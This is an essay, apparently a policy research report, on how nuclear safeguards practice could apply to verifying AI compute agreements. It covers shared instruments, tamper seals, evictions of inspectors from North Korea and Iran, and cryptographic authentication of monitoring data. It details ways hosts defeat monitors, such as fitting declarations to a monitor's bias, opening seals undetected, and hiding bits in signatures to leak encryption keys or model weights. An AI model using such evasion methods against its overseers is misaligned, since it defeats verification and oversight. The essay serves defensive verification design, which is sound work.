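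An operator that has to declare first cannot tell whether the detector reads high or low. If it declares 990 grams for a can that holds 1,000, and the detector reads 1 per cent high, the two figures differ by 20 grams. One such difference might fall within the tolerated margin, but over 800 cans the differences would add up to 16 kilograms, because they are all in the same direction.

Delaying the release of data gives less protection once the operator has seen enough old readings to work out an instrument's constant bias. This is a good reason never to share some of the data. Even data about the equipment's condition can help an operator cheat. Tolk and Zendel note that an operator with access to the data knows when a device has failed and can choose that moment to act. If a motion sensor switches on a camera, inspectors need to disguise the signal between them, or the operator could learn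 by trial how much movement goes unnoticed. An AI host could use early access to a monitor in the same way, by fitting its declared workloads to the monitor's errors.

### The state as assumed adversary

Tolk and colleagues say that reviewers assume the attacker is the plant's operator, supported by the host state. Tolk and Zendel call this the "National Level Threat". In their description, the attacker knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret cryptographic keys. It can probably obtain a copy of the equipment and practise on it for as long as it likes. It employs experts in cryptography, has a nation's computing power, and may know of unpublished software flaws.

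If the inspected party's technicians damage a sealed enclosure while breaking in, its factories can make an exact counterfeit. The inspected party has free access to everything outside the enclosures, including the signal cables, and can pick up stray electromagnetic emissions that show when a measurement is under way. It can also leave the instrument alone and change what the instrument measures, for example by putting shielding or an extra radiation source beside the sample.

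Under these assumptions, the instrument's protection has to come from the keys, from enclosures that reveal tampering, and from inspectors who examine those enclosures, because keeping the design secret cannot protect it. The assumptions also fit AI hosts, which employ some of the world's best security engineers.

They are a standard for designers and do not measure how often states cheat. Tolk and Zendel report that people often ask whether anyone has ever tampered with the agency's equipment, and write that without adequate protection the only valid answer is "I don't know". Partners in joint use also ask why the agency does not trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that the trust these partners want would often let them alter the equipment or the data, and the agency could then no longer call its conclusions independent. The precautions also benefit honest operators. Tolk and colleagues note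 that a data error in an unprotected system can put a legitimate plant under suspicion of diverting material.

### Whether sharing is worth the trouble

Tolk and Zendel give four reasons for joint use. The agency may get data that its own equipment could not collect. It can split the costs with the operator or the state. Operators may find inspections less of a burden, and inspectors and technicians may receive less radiation. At large automated plants, where the instruments are expensive and sit deep inside the process, Tolk and Zendel regard sharing as the only way for the agency to meet its goals.

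The objections to sharing equipment are mostly about control. Outsiders may doubt that a conclusion is independent if it rests on shared equipment, and the agency may struggle to prove that the data are genuine. A partner that knows exactly how an instrument performs, or sees its data directly, can defeat it more easily. The extra protection that shared equipment needs may also cost more than a separate instrument.

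That last objection undermines the main argument for sharing instruments, which is that it saves money. The IAEA guide of 2014 turned the objection into a test that the cost of authentication should not exceed the expected savings. The guide keeps the older requirement that sharing must not weaken independent verification, but it is more permissive about sharing data. Tolk and Zendel had described a general policy of avoiding data sharing, with exceptions in almost every joint-use arrangement. According to the guide, the agency usually shares data with the state authority on agreed terms, and sometimes takes the full set itself while the authority receives a part.

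Later work from Sandia focuses more on attacks through software and suppliers. In *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, Haddal, DeLand and colleagues follow an instrument from its first specification to its disposal. They observe that safeguards equipment is at high risk while in use because it stands in somebody else's plant, whereas in most industries equipment in use is fairly safe because its owner controls access to it. They also describe vulnerability reviewers from a different national support programme than the one developing the instrument.

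Haddal and colleagues also warn that an instrument can take several years to approve, so its defences may be out of date when it enters service. The 2014 guide says that installed systems commonly stay unchanged for more than a decade. That pace would fit poorly with AI data centres, where operators may replace whole generations of chips in that time.

In *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards*, Sandia researchers Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019) looked for places where operators and inspectors could share equipment with the least trouble. They chose plants that pack spent reactor fuel into canisters for permanent burial. Cranes and transport vehicles there already record the weight of what they carry and where it goes. The operator is unlikely to consider those data secret, and inspectors need them badly because nobody will measure the fuel again once it is underground.

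### Copying the operator's signal

Signal branching lets the operator keep its instrument and gives the inspector a protected copy of the output. For the weight sensor on one of those cranes, a small device sits on the sensor's cable, as close to the sensor as possible. The original signal still goes to the operator's control room. The device copies the data, digitally signs the copy with a key the operator does not have, and sends it to the inspector. If anyone changes the copy later, the signature will no longer match. The signature also covers a time stamp, so the operator cannot pass off last week's data as today's.

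The distance between a sensor and the equipment that signs its data matters because the operator can alter anything that travels unprotected between them. Tolk and colleagues describe a plant where designers had put the electronics far from the sensors and builders had laid the connecting cables without tamper-indicating conduit, a pipe that shows if somebody has opened it. When the mistake was found, contractors had to fit several hundred metres of conduit in a finished building. Inspectors then had to check the conduit and the seals on its junction boxes, sometimes in places that need scaffolding. Signing the data beside the sensors would have avoided much of this work, because signed data can travel over untrusted equipment. In at least one installation, the agency's signed data crossed the host country's network and were stored on its computers.

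Signatures let the inspector detect false records, but the host can still delete records or cut the connection. If the records are numbered consecutively, the inspector will at least notice that some are missing.

Sandia's Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) is a device of this kind. According to Finch and colleagues, it runs unattended and produces a secure byte-by-byte replica of the operator's data stream without interfering with the plant. Sandia and its partners field-tested EDAS at Springfields, a nuclear fuel factory in north-west England. A test at a cooperative factory can show that a branch works on real equipment and that an operator can tolerate it, but it provides much less evidence about whether the device would withstand a state that had a copy and spent a year trying to defeat it.

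Branching also leaves the sensor under the operator's control. A miscalibrated scale or a dummy weight on the crane would defeat EDAS, just as the gauze defeated Xi'an's air monitors. Inspectors can seal the sensor, test it with a known weight, or check its readings against other instruments. On a crane, a change in weight should coincide with a recorded movement, so an operator who wanted to cheat would have to falsify both.

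The operator also sees its own readings immediately, so the agency can no longer protect itself by making the operator declare first. This is a serious weakness where a plant could lose material a few grams at a time, but it matters less where inspectors need to know whether a canister weighing many tonnes has moved. Branching therefore best suits signals that are hard to fake consistently and for which small errors are unimportant. In a data centre, a coarse record of power use might qualify more easily than an exact count of computations.

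### Sharing on a large scale at Rokkasho

Finch and colleagues cite the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan as an example of the IAEA's experience with shared equipment. Japan designed it to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year and extract about 8 tonnes of plutonium. At that scale the MUF calculation is too imprecise to rely on alone, because an error of only 1 per cent in a year's plutonium throughput would be about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore need to follow the material through the plant as well as count it at the end.

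Most of the plutonium is in solution, in tanks and pipes behind heavy shielding. A complete second set of instruments there would have been enormously expensive, so the IAEA shares equipment with Japan's own safeguards inspectors. The two inspectorates also share a laboratory on the site, so they don't have to ship every radioactive sample to Austria. They attached their own precise pressure gauges to the operator's measuring tubes for the tanks most important to the plutonium accounts, but they use the operator's signals for many others.

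This division of effort is sensible because it gives inspectors more control where a false reading would do the most harm. Elsewhere, they use the operator's data to check that the overall picture is consistent. Tolk and Zendel say the agency can use even untrusted operator data for these checks.

Rokkasho is weaker evidence about hostile hosts because Japan wanted to convince the world that its plutonium was for peaceful use, and it helped pay for the monitoring system. The plant began trial runs with spent fuel in 2006, but long delays have left it with little record of full-scale operation. The case shows that an inspector can share hundreds of measurements with a willing state if planning starts before the plant is built.

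### Eviction from North Korea

Every arrangement described so far works only as long as the host admits the inspector. North Korea has twice ended IAEA monitoring at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its reactor there and put about 8,000 spent fuel rods under IAEA seal. In December 2002 it asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras, then cut seals and disabled cameras itself. It expelled the inspectors at the end of the month, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

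The IAEA knew within days that the freeze was over. It also knew how many rods were in the storage pond, which let outside analysts estimate how much plutonium North Korea could extract. The agency's board reported the matter to the UN Security Council in February 2003. North Korea still extracted the plutonium and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor another shutdown. In April 2009 North Korea ordered them out again, and this time the inspectors removed the seals and switched off the cameras themselves before leaving. North Korea conducted its second nuclear test about six weeks later. The IAEA has not returned, and it watches Yongbyon mainly through satellite images, which can show steam, vehicles and new buildings, but not how much plutonium the plant produced in a given month.

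North Korea had already destroyed some evidence in 1994 without touching a camera. When it unloaded the reactor, the IAEA wanted to set aside selected rods and record where each had been in the core. Measuring those rods could have shown how long the fuel had been inside, and so whether North Korea had secretly removed an earlier load to extract plutonium. The operators mixed up the rods as they unloaded them, which made it permanently impossible to reconstruct the reactor's history that way.

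### Iran and the missing recordings

Iran withdrew its cooperation more gradually. Under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, it had accepted extra monitoring, including cameras in the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021 it stopped applying these measures. It left the cameras running but kept the footage, which it said it would erase if the United States did not lift sanctions. The IAEA owned and serviced the cameras but could not see the footage.

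In June 2021 a sabotage attack on a workshop at Karaj, Iran, destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there and badly damaged another. Iran removed all four, and when it later showed them to inspectors, the recording from the destroyed camera was missing. Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs might have used the cameras to prepare the attack. The IAEA rejected the idea, but agreed to let Iranian security experts examine a sample camera before it installed replacements. A host that has not certified a camera to its own satisfaction has a reason, or an excuse, to refuse it, even when the inspector is an international body.

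In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised Iran, Iran removed 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment. This was a more serious loss than the withheld recordings. Iran could in principle have handed those over, and the agency could have used them to reconstruct how many centrifuge parts each workshop had made. After the cameras were removed, there was no footage of later work to hand over. The agency later concluded that it could not re-establish how many centrifuges Iran had produced.

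Ordinary inspections under INFCIRC/153 continued at the enrichment plants, so inspectors could still count the centrifuges installed there and measure the enriched uranium they produced. The count gave them a minimum for the total number of centrifuges Iran had made, but it did not include machines stored elsewhere.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attacks nine days later. The IAEA itself stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for their safety. Iran then suspended cooperation under a law that took effect on 2 July. The two sides agreed in September on procedures for the inspectors' return, but Iran declared that agreement void in November, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

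Iran admitted inspectors to undamaged facilities before February 2026, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. Further American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February. Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently on 12–15 September, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

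The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, when the bombing started. It had verified 432.9 kilograms of this. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month, but they have not been able to confirm the stockpile's size, composition or location since June 2025.

Inspectors know even less about a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. As of its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

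Satellite images have filled only a little of the gap. They showed the IAEA regular vehicle traffic outside a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. They also showed activity at the bombed enrichment sites of Natanz and Fordow, but WDEF quotes the agency's warning that it could not confirm the purpose of the work without going there. The agency can use the images to decide where to request access, but Iran can refuse.

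Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the United States and three European powers accuse Iran of stonewalling and say no technical obstacle to inspections remains. Iran's ambassador replies that they are blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. In its letters to the agency, Iran cites continuing American threats. The Associated Press reports that Iran also complained about a US reward of up to 20 million dollars for information about its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep its data confidential. A host at risk of attack has reason to fear that an inspector's records might help an enemy choose targets, whether or not that fear is its real motive.

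### What an inspector keeps after a refusal

An inspector that owns its instruments can make secret cheating so difficult that a host has to refuse inspection openly instead. Such a refusal has consequences under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, which lets the IAEA's board report a state once it finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted. The board does not have to prove diversion. It made that finding about Iran on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began. In the deterrence condition p × C > G, an open refusal makes p almost equal to one, so deterrence then depends on whether other states impose a large enough penalty, which they did not do for North Korea.

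Refusal is also ambiguous evidence, because it proves that the host has stopped cooperating but doesn't show why. Iran might refuse because it is hiding uranium, because it fears another attack, or because access is its best bargaining chip. A more complete record from before the refusal narrows the possibilities. If inspectors knew the size of the stockpile to within a few kilograms on their last day of access, they can at least say how much uranium is in question.

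How much inspectors can learn after losing access depends on the type of evidence. Uranium lasts, so if Iran readmits the inspectors, they can weigh what remains and take samples that may show its enrichment level. They may still be unable to explain a shortfall, because bombs could have buried or scattered some of the material and Iran could have moved the rest. The number of centrifuges made in an unmonitored workshop is much harder to establish, because the finished machines could be anywhere.

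A computation may leave even less behind. Inspectors readmitted to a data centre after six months could count the chips but could not tell from them what had been computed. The host could have trained a forbidden model, copied its weights to another building and wiped the machines. If signed records left the building every hour, inspectors would lose only the information from after their eviction, and an unexpected gap in the records would alert them. The IAEA prefers to send its data to its own offices where it can, but according to the IAEA guide, it has to negotiate with the state over whether plant data may leave the site.

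## What can a seal prove about equipment left with the host?

Inspectors rely largely on seals to find out whether anybody opened an instrument while they were away. A seal is meant to make it hard to open the instrument without leaving evidence. Most seals are easy to break, so they don't keep people out the way a lock does.

A seal is useful evidence about the equipment only if the inspector can recognise it as the one they left, examine it properly and trust its history. If someone had unsupervised access to the seal before the inspector attached it, its perfect condition a year later proves very little.

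The IAEA (2022) treats a seal as one component of a "sealing system", along with the container and whatever attaches the seal to it, such as a wire. Inspectors have to examine all three, because somebody could remove the back panel of a cabinet and leave the seal on its front door intact.

Inspectors also learn nothing from a seal until they check it. In June 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that the first goal of a return to Iran would be to check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). The inspectors will also have to examine any containers or surrounding rooms that bombs have damaged.

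### How inspectors read a seal

The IAEA has used metal cap seals since the 1960s. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes a coin-sized device made of copper and brass. The inspector threads a wire through the hasp of a container, brings the ends together inside the seal and snaps the cap shut. The inner surfaces carry unique markings, which the IAEA records before it issues the seal. On a later visit, the inspector checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal to Vienna, where specialists compare the markings with the record. The host cannot influence that examination, but the inspector leaves the plant without knowing the result.

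A newer design, the field verifiable passive seal, removes that delay. The inspector takes three reference photographs when attaching it and sends them to headquarters. On the next visit, the inspector photographs the seal again through a special lens and compares the images on the spot. The lens, phone and software then become monitoring instruments too. If the host's security service had an hour alone with them in a hotel room, the inspector could no longer rely on a result that shows no tampering.

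Both of these are passive seals, with no electronics. Active seals contain a battery and a circuit that monitors a loop, often an optical fibre, and records each time somebody opens or closes it. Inspectors can reuse them and sometimes read them remotely. The IAEA's newest active seal, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, uses asymmetric cryptography, in which one key signs a record and a different key checks it. This is useful when several parties want to read the same seal, because with a single shared key, anyone able to check a record could also forge one.

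Inspectors can also use a surface that nobody can reproduce. Late in the Cold War, Sandia developed a missile tag made of tiny reflective crystals scattered at random in clear plastic. The crystals produce a different pattern of glints from each angle of light. Such a tag identifies an object, and it can also work as a seal if it lies across a joint. The IAEA now uses a similar method on spent fuel casks in Canada, mapping the fine relief of the weld that closes each cask with a laser.

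The IAEA verified about 25,800 seals or containment systems in 2024. The 2021 total was 27,900 seals, more than 17,000 of them passive. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the field verifiable seal is gradually replacing the metal cap, and the new active seal had reached eight facilities in four countries by mid-2025.

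### Who supplies, applies and reads it?

In ordinary IAEA practice, the agency does all three. The operator may break a seal in an emergency or, if the state and the agency have agreed to it, remove one after giving notice. The agency still decides what a broken seal means. When an inspector leaves a device, the seal in effect extends the inspector's sole control of it through the months when no inspector is present.

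In the European Union, Euratom inspects many of the same plants as the IAEA. The two can share a seal instead of attaching and checking one each, and they agree on where to verify it. But each then depends on how the other stored, attached and examined the seal. That risk is reasonable between two inspectorates that have long worked together, although the IAEA still has to reach its own conclusions about Euratom's member states.

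The superpowers' arms control treaties left more to the host. Under START, signed in 1991, each side marked its own mobile missiles with serial numbers, using its own technology, and the other side's inspectors read them. New START, which expired in February 2026, extended this to other missiles and to heavy bombers. A serial number helps inspectors count missiles and notice inconsistencies, but it is much weaker evidence than a seal because the host can make another plate with the same number.

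Seals had a larger role where equipment was supposed to stay unused. Under a 1997 agreement on reactors that had made plutonium for weapons, the United States and Russia could each send monitors to seal the other's closed reactors and return to check the seals. A closed reactor is easy to seal because nobody has a legitimate reason to restart it.

### Why put two seals on one box?

Suppose a network tap sits in a locked box in an American data centre under an agreement with China. The Chinese inspectors would put their own seal on the box to help them tell whether the Americans have opened it to falsify its readings. The Americans would add a seal to help them tell whether a visiting inspector has opened it to add a transmitter or remove a memory chip full of customers' data.

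Separate seals suit rivals better than a single common seal, because whoever made the common seal might be able to make a второй one. With separate seals, neither side has to trust the other's workmanship. The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, applied a similar principle to inspection equipment stored in the host country. The storeroom had a "dual key" system, so nobody could enter unless both sides were present.

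Two seals cannot reveal a fault that was in the box before the parties closed it. Either side can also break its own seal and blame the other. A camera pointed at the box would help settle such a dispute.

The IAEA also normally applies two containment or surveillance measures of its own, such as a seal and a camera, where nuclear material would be very difficult to measure again. This way, one failure does not force it to reopen a cask.

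### What happened when laboratories tested seals

The best-known public studies come from a team at Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, reports that the team had spent 13 years on tamper detection and assessed hundreds of seals and cargo security programmes. The team counts a seal as defeated if somebody can open and reseal it, or replace it with a counterfeit, without detection.

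*Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* examined 79 designs, some of which were in use or under consideration for nuclear security and arms control. Quick, low-tech methods defeated all 79. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, which was particularly concerned with tampering with computers and storage media, Johnston and Garcia expanded the sample to 94 seals, including electronic ones, and defeated them all.

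By 2006 the team had studied 244 seal designs, about 19 per cent of which had some role in nuclear safeguards. The median attack took 43 seconds. A seal's price barely predicted how long it resisted attack (the correlation was only 0.10), and its level of technology predicted this almost as poorly. Johnston's group later moved to Argonne National Laboratory, where it continued this work and reached much the same conclusions.

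These results are discouraging, but they don't show that seals are useless. The researchers did not choose seals at random from those in service, and they had time to practise, though a hostile state could practise too. The studies also predate the IAEA's newest seals, so they don't show how well those would resist tampering. Los Alamos National Laboratory itself cautioned that defeating one seal does not mean a whole security programme has failed. The study of 79 seals found that minor, cheap changes could greatly improve many of them.

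The United States and Russia did not keep the general problem secret from each other. Johnston (2006), in *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, presented the team's approach in Moscow to a joint US-Russian working group on such seals.

### Why procedure often matters more than design

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Tamper Indicating Seals* (2006) notes that defeating a seal is mostly about fooling people. A forger needs only a copy good enough to pass the check the inspector actually makes. An inspector who only reads the serial number may accept a crude copy of an excellent seal. With a reference photograph, a few minutes and some training in spotting tampering, the inspector may catch a good copy, even if the original seal was mediocre.

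A seal's value as evidence also depends on what happens before and after the check. The inspectorate has to store unused seals where the host cannot study or take them, record which seal went where, and keep that record from the host. It must account for used seals too, because their parts might help a forger. Somebody also has to decide what to do about a seal that looks slightly odd. If reporting it means days of argument with the host and a missed flight, tired inspectors will be tempted to dismiss it as wear and tear.

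This gives a rival state some reason for hope, because it can train its own people and control its own records even when it has no influence over the host's building. But good procedure takes time at every seal, so an inspector with too many seals will do the job badly.

### Sealing a rack, a junction or a monitoring box

A seal on a data-centre rack (a cabinet of chips) could show whether anybody had opened the rack to add, remove or rewire chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors could begin by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to confirm that declared chips stay there. Seals would reduce the need to recount the chips.

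A seal on a cable junction would protect a limit on communication between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's text answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups. Inspectors could seal the junction where the slow link leaves the group, but they would also have to confirm that no other cable leaves it.

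A monitoring box needs a tamper-indicating enclosure. A seal on the lid protects only the lid, so the walls have to show damage too. Designers can use a surface finish that is hard to repair invisibly, such as anodised aluminium, and avoid removable panels and hidden corners. An active enclosure also has sensors or a fine conductive mesh lining the walls. If these detect an intrusion, the device erases its signing key, and whoever opened the box can no longer produce readings that the inspector will accept. But a knock or a power fault can also erase the key, leaving the instrument useless until an inspector replaces it.

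Small boxes are much easier to enclose than racks. A rack of recent AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, so its enclosure needs openings for power cables and usually coolant pipes. It also needs openings for many data cables, and inspectors have to examine every opening. Engineers also build individual chips into protective packages, but attacks on those packages are part of a separate question, whether the host's own chips can serve as instruments.

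Inspectors can recount the chips in a rack if somebody has broken its seal, much as the IAEA can remeasure nuclear material. But if somebody has opened a network monitor, its readings since the last good inspection are in doubt, and inspectors can't go back and capture the traffic it should have recorded.

### How many times a month does somebody need to get in?

Spent fuel can sit in a cask for years, whereas computers break down constantly. Take an imaginary data centre with 1,000 racks of 72 chips each. Assume that 4 per cent of the chips need physical replacement in a year, and that each rack needs two other repairs, for example to a power supply or a leaking hose. These are round numbers for illustration and not measurements from a real site. If technicians open a rack separately for each repair, the number of openings per month is:

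1,000 × (72 × 0.04 + 2) ÷ 12 ≈ 407

That is more than 13 a day. Halving both failure rates would still leave about 200 a month. With one seal per rack, the site would use up about 4,900 seals a year, nearly a fifth of the number the IAEA verified worldwide in 2024.

At least two people have to attend each opening. The host's technician makes the repair, and the inspector's representative checks the old seal, watches the work, records what went in and out, and attaches a new seal. The host will probably want a security escort as well, because the representative stands beside an open rack 13 times a day.

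If each visit takes an hour and a half, the inspector's side has 610 hours of work a month. Keeping one person on duty around the clock would provide 730 hours, but repairs come in clusters, so they would often have to wait. Keeping two on duty would be more realistic, which means employing about ten people to allow for shifts, holidays and illness. Together they would work 2,190 eight-hour days a year, compared with the 14,777 days the IAEA spent in the field in 2024 across all the countries it inspected.

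The host could save up its repairs for one visit a month. On average, about 334 racks would then need opening, fewer than the number of faults because some racks would have had more than one. How much capacity the host loses by waiting depends on how the computers fail. If a broken chip sits idle while its neighbours keep working, the host loses about 0.2 per cent of its chips at any time. If any fault stops the whole rack, almost 18 per cent of the racks would be out of action on average, which no commercial host would accept.

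Electronic seals offer another compromise. A technician could open a rack alone at two in the morning, and the seal would record when the rack was opened and closed. An inspector could later compare that record with the repair log and recount the chips in a random tenth of the opened racks. This might catch a host that removes chips repeatedly. But it would be a bad arrangement for a monitoring box, because 40 minutes of sole access could be enough to make everything the box records afterwards unreliable.

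Sealing fewer things helps much more. If the host divided its 72,000 chips into groups of 128, it would have 563 groups. If each group had one sealed junction that needed repair every two years, inspectors would attend about 23 openings a month, which a small resident team could manage. The host's technicians would still have access to the racks, however, so inspectors would need another way to tell whether anybody had run an extra cable between them.

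### Where cameras and guards do better

A camera can show what happened during an opening, while a seal at best shows that an opening took place. At the end of 2024 the IAEA had 1,359 cameras operating or ready for use at 231 facilities, and it shared another 411 that belonged to state or regional authorities. Cameras need light, power, a clear view and somebody to review the pictures. The IAEA has authorised software to help review them at seven facilities in Canada. In a data centre, a camera over an aisle could reveal an extra cable or a trolley of chips leaving the room. It might also record screens, equipment layouts and the habits of security staff, whereas a seal reveals almost nothing that the host would want to hide.

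Laser curtains fall between the two. They detect movement into a defined area, and at the end of 2024 the IAEA had them at five facilities in four countries as an alternative to sealing each cask. They work well in a store that people rarely enter, but in a busy data hall every repair would set them off.

Guards can ask questions and intervene before the damage is done. They can also look where they should not, take bribes or fall asleep, and staffing each post around the clock takes about five people. Guards make the most sense at a few doors that all chips must pass through, with cameras over the aisles and seals on the monitors and junctions. The cameras need protection too, and Wagman notes that inspectors already seal theirs.

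## How can two rivals trust the same instrument?

A seal can show that nobody has opened an instrument since the parties closed it, but not that the instrument was sound when they closed it. Gustavus Simmons, who led cryptographic research at Sandia, worked on an early version of this problem. The United States and the Soviet Union were considering limits on underground nuclear tests, and each would want seismic stations near the other's test sites. The stations would run unattended, and the two sides had no third party they both trusted to look after them.

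### A seismometer in the rival's ground

According to *Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson, 2020), engineers place the seismometers in a steel tube inside a drill hole, then fill the hole with concrete. Anyone who digs towards the seismometers shakes the ground, so they will probably record the attempt. Surprise inspections add some protection.

The readings are much easier to tamper with once they leave the hole, because they travel through the host's territory. The host could replace the record of an explosion with the record of a quiet day. The inspector could prevent this by encrypting everything with a key that only it knows, since the host could not then produce a false message that decrypts to sensible readings. But the host would have a foreign transmitter on its soil sending messages it could not read, and it would have good reason to suspect espionage, as Iraq later did of UN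 inspectors' equipment.

Simmons therefore looked for a way to authenticate the data without hiding them. *Authentication Without Secrets* (Pierson and Robertson, 2015) quotes the two conditions he set. The inspector recognises a message as genuine because, once decrypted, it contains information the inspector expects, such as an agreed pattern. The host decrypts the same message and confirms that it contains the readings the host expected and nothing else.

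The type of cryptography determines when the host can make this check. A single shared key would also let the host forge messages, so the inspector has to withhold the key until after transmission. The host then discovers a smuggled secret only after it has left the country. With asymmetric (public-key) cryptography, the host can have the checking key from the start and read each message before releasing it, while the signing key stays in the drill hole.

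The parties also need protection from forged records and from false denials of genuine ones. If the inspector's engineers install the signing key, they can keep a copy and fabricate the record of a test that never happened. Anderson adds that a party could disown a genuine record by saying that the official responsible for the key had defected. The station therefore had to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever knew them.

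Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, went further and linked two or more authentication channels, one for each participant. Suppose the host, the inspector and a third state each supply a signing module, and a record is valid only if it has all three signatures. Even a host that steals the third state's key can't forge a record without the inspector's. Each participant has to trust only the part it contributed, and outside arbiters can rely on the result because forging it would require all the participants to collude.

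Simmons concluded that a "complete technical solution" was available, but the problem it solves is narrow. Simmons assumes that a sound measuring system already exists and considers only tampering with its data. If somebody had built the seismometer to ignore certain explosions, every signature would still be valid. The scheme also depends on keeping the authentication keys secret, even though the messages themselves are not. Pierson and Robertson call such systems "brittle", because an adversary who extracts the key from a device can forge whatever that device was meant to authenticate.

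The approach later spread to monitoring by many countries at once. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Sandia recommended public-key authentication for a worldwide network of stations. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* covers stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and report by email. It proposes using an ordinary email standard that attaches a digital signature to each message.

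### A message inside the signature

In 1983 Simmons showed that a host could read every word of a message and still miss a second message hidden in its signature, through what he called a subliminal channel. Many signature schemes mix a fresh random number into each signature, so the same message has a huge number of valid signatures. A dishonest device can keep generating them until one contains a pattern that means something to the device's maker. The host sees a valid signature that looks as random as any other.

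A few hidden bits can do serious damage. Anderson describes an American proposal from the Carter years to shuffle 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, so that the Soviet Union could verify the number of missiles without learning where to aim. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report only whether a missile was there, and an American facility would forward the report to Moscow. But ten extra bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a sensor would need only about a thousand attempts to find a signature containing them. Moscow could have used those bits to learn which silos to target. The United States never put the scheme into use.

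One remedy is a scheme such as deterministic RSA, which allows only one valid signature for each message, so the device has nothing to choose. Desmedt's *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (1988) instead gives the host a part in the calculation. The inspector's headquarters sends random questions to the station, which can answer them correctly only if it holds the right key. The host relays the exchange and mixes in its own random numbers, which remove any pattern the station put into its answers. Headquarters can still tell that the answers are genuine. The inspector has to trust the host not to help leak its own secrets, but doesn't have to trust it to be honest about the readings.

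Desmedt also adds steps that stop headquarters from hiding messages in its questions. Such messages could matter as much as the leak, since one could activate a hidden switch. But the protocol deals only with digital messages. A station could also send information by slightly varying the timing or shape of its signal, and Desmedt relies on separate work by Simmons to prevent that.

The same rough arithmetic shows that limiting how much data a monitor may send protects an AI data centre's large secrets much better than its small ones. Suppose a dishonest monitor sends one signed report a second and hides ten bits in each. It would need more than 25,000 years to smuggle out a terabyte of model weights, but only 26 seconds to smuggle out a 256-bit encryption key. Somebody who had already copied the encrypted weights could then use the key to read them.

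### Whose aircraft and whose detector?

Treaties differ on who supplies the equipment, depending mostly on what it might reveal. The Treaty on Open Skies, which took effect in 2002, lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The observing state can bring its own aircraft, but the observed state may insist on supplying one instead, which is known as the "taxi option", according to the encyclopedia entry *Treaty on Open Skies*.

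A host that fears hidden sensors in a foreign aircraft can supply its own aircraft instead, but the inspector then has to worry that the host's camera will be poor. Under the treaty, member states therefore certify every aircraft and its sensors beforehand, and inspectors may examine them again before a flight. The treaty lets the camera show detail no finer than 30 centimetres, which makes it easy to test. If it photographs a pattern of bars on the ground, both sides can see whether the picture is too sharp or too blurred. UNIDIR's *Open Skies*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes trial flights and trial certifications that let states practise the procedure as well as negotiate it.

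*Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019) notes that both sides also receive copies of the images. This leaves much less room to dispute the data, but it is possible only because the host is willing to let the inspector see everything the camera records. The host can move its most secret equipment indoors before the aircraft arrives, whereas an AI company can't move its model out of the data centre before an inspection.

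Members can also block certification for political reasons. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Russian Plane Permission for Reconnaissance Flights, Official Says* reports that 22 member states approved a new Russian aircraft in 2018 after a ten-day inspection, but the head of the American delegation refused to sign and gave no reason. Because certification had to be unanimous, this blocked the aircraft until Washington relented later that month. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021. An AI agreement with the same unanimity rule would let any member delay a new instrument, perhaps until the chips it was meant to monitor were obsolete.

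Missile treaties let inspectors bring some of their own equipment. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors used neutron detectors outside sealed Soviet missile canisters to tell a permitted missile with one warhead from a banned one with three. The Soviet Union could accept this because a coarse count of neutrons revealed little about how the warheads worked. New START inspectors could require the host to let them count a missile's re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry its warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. They counted by eye, and the host could cover the cones to hide their exact shape.

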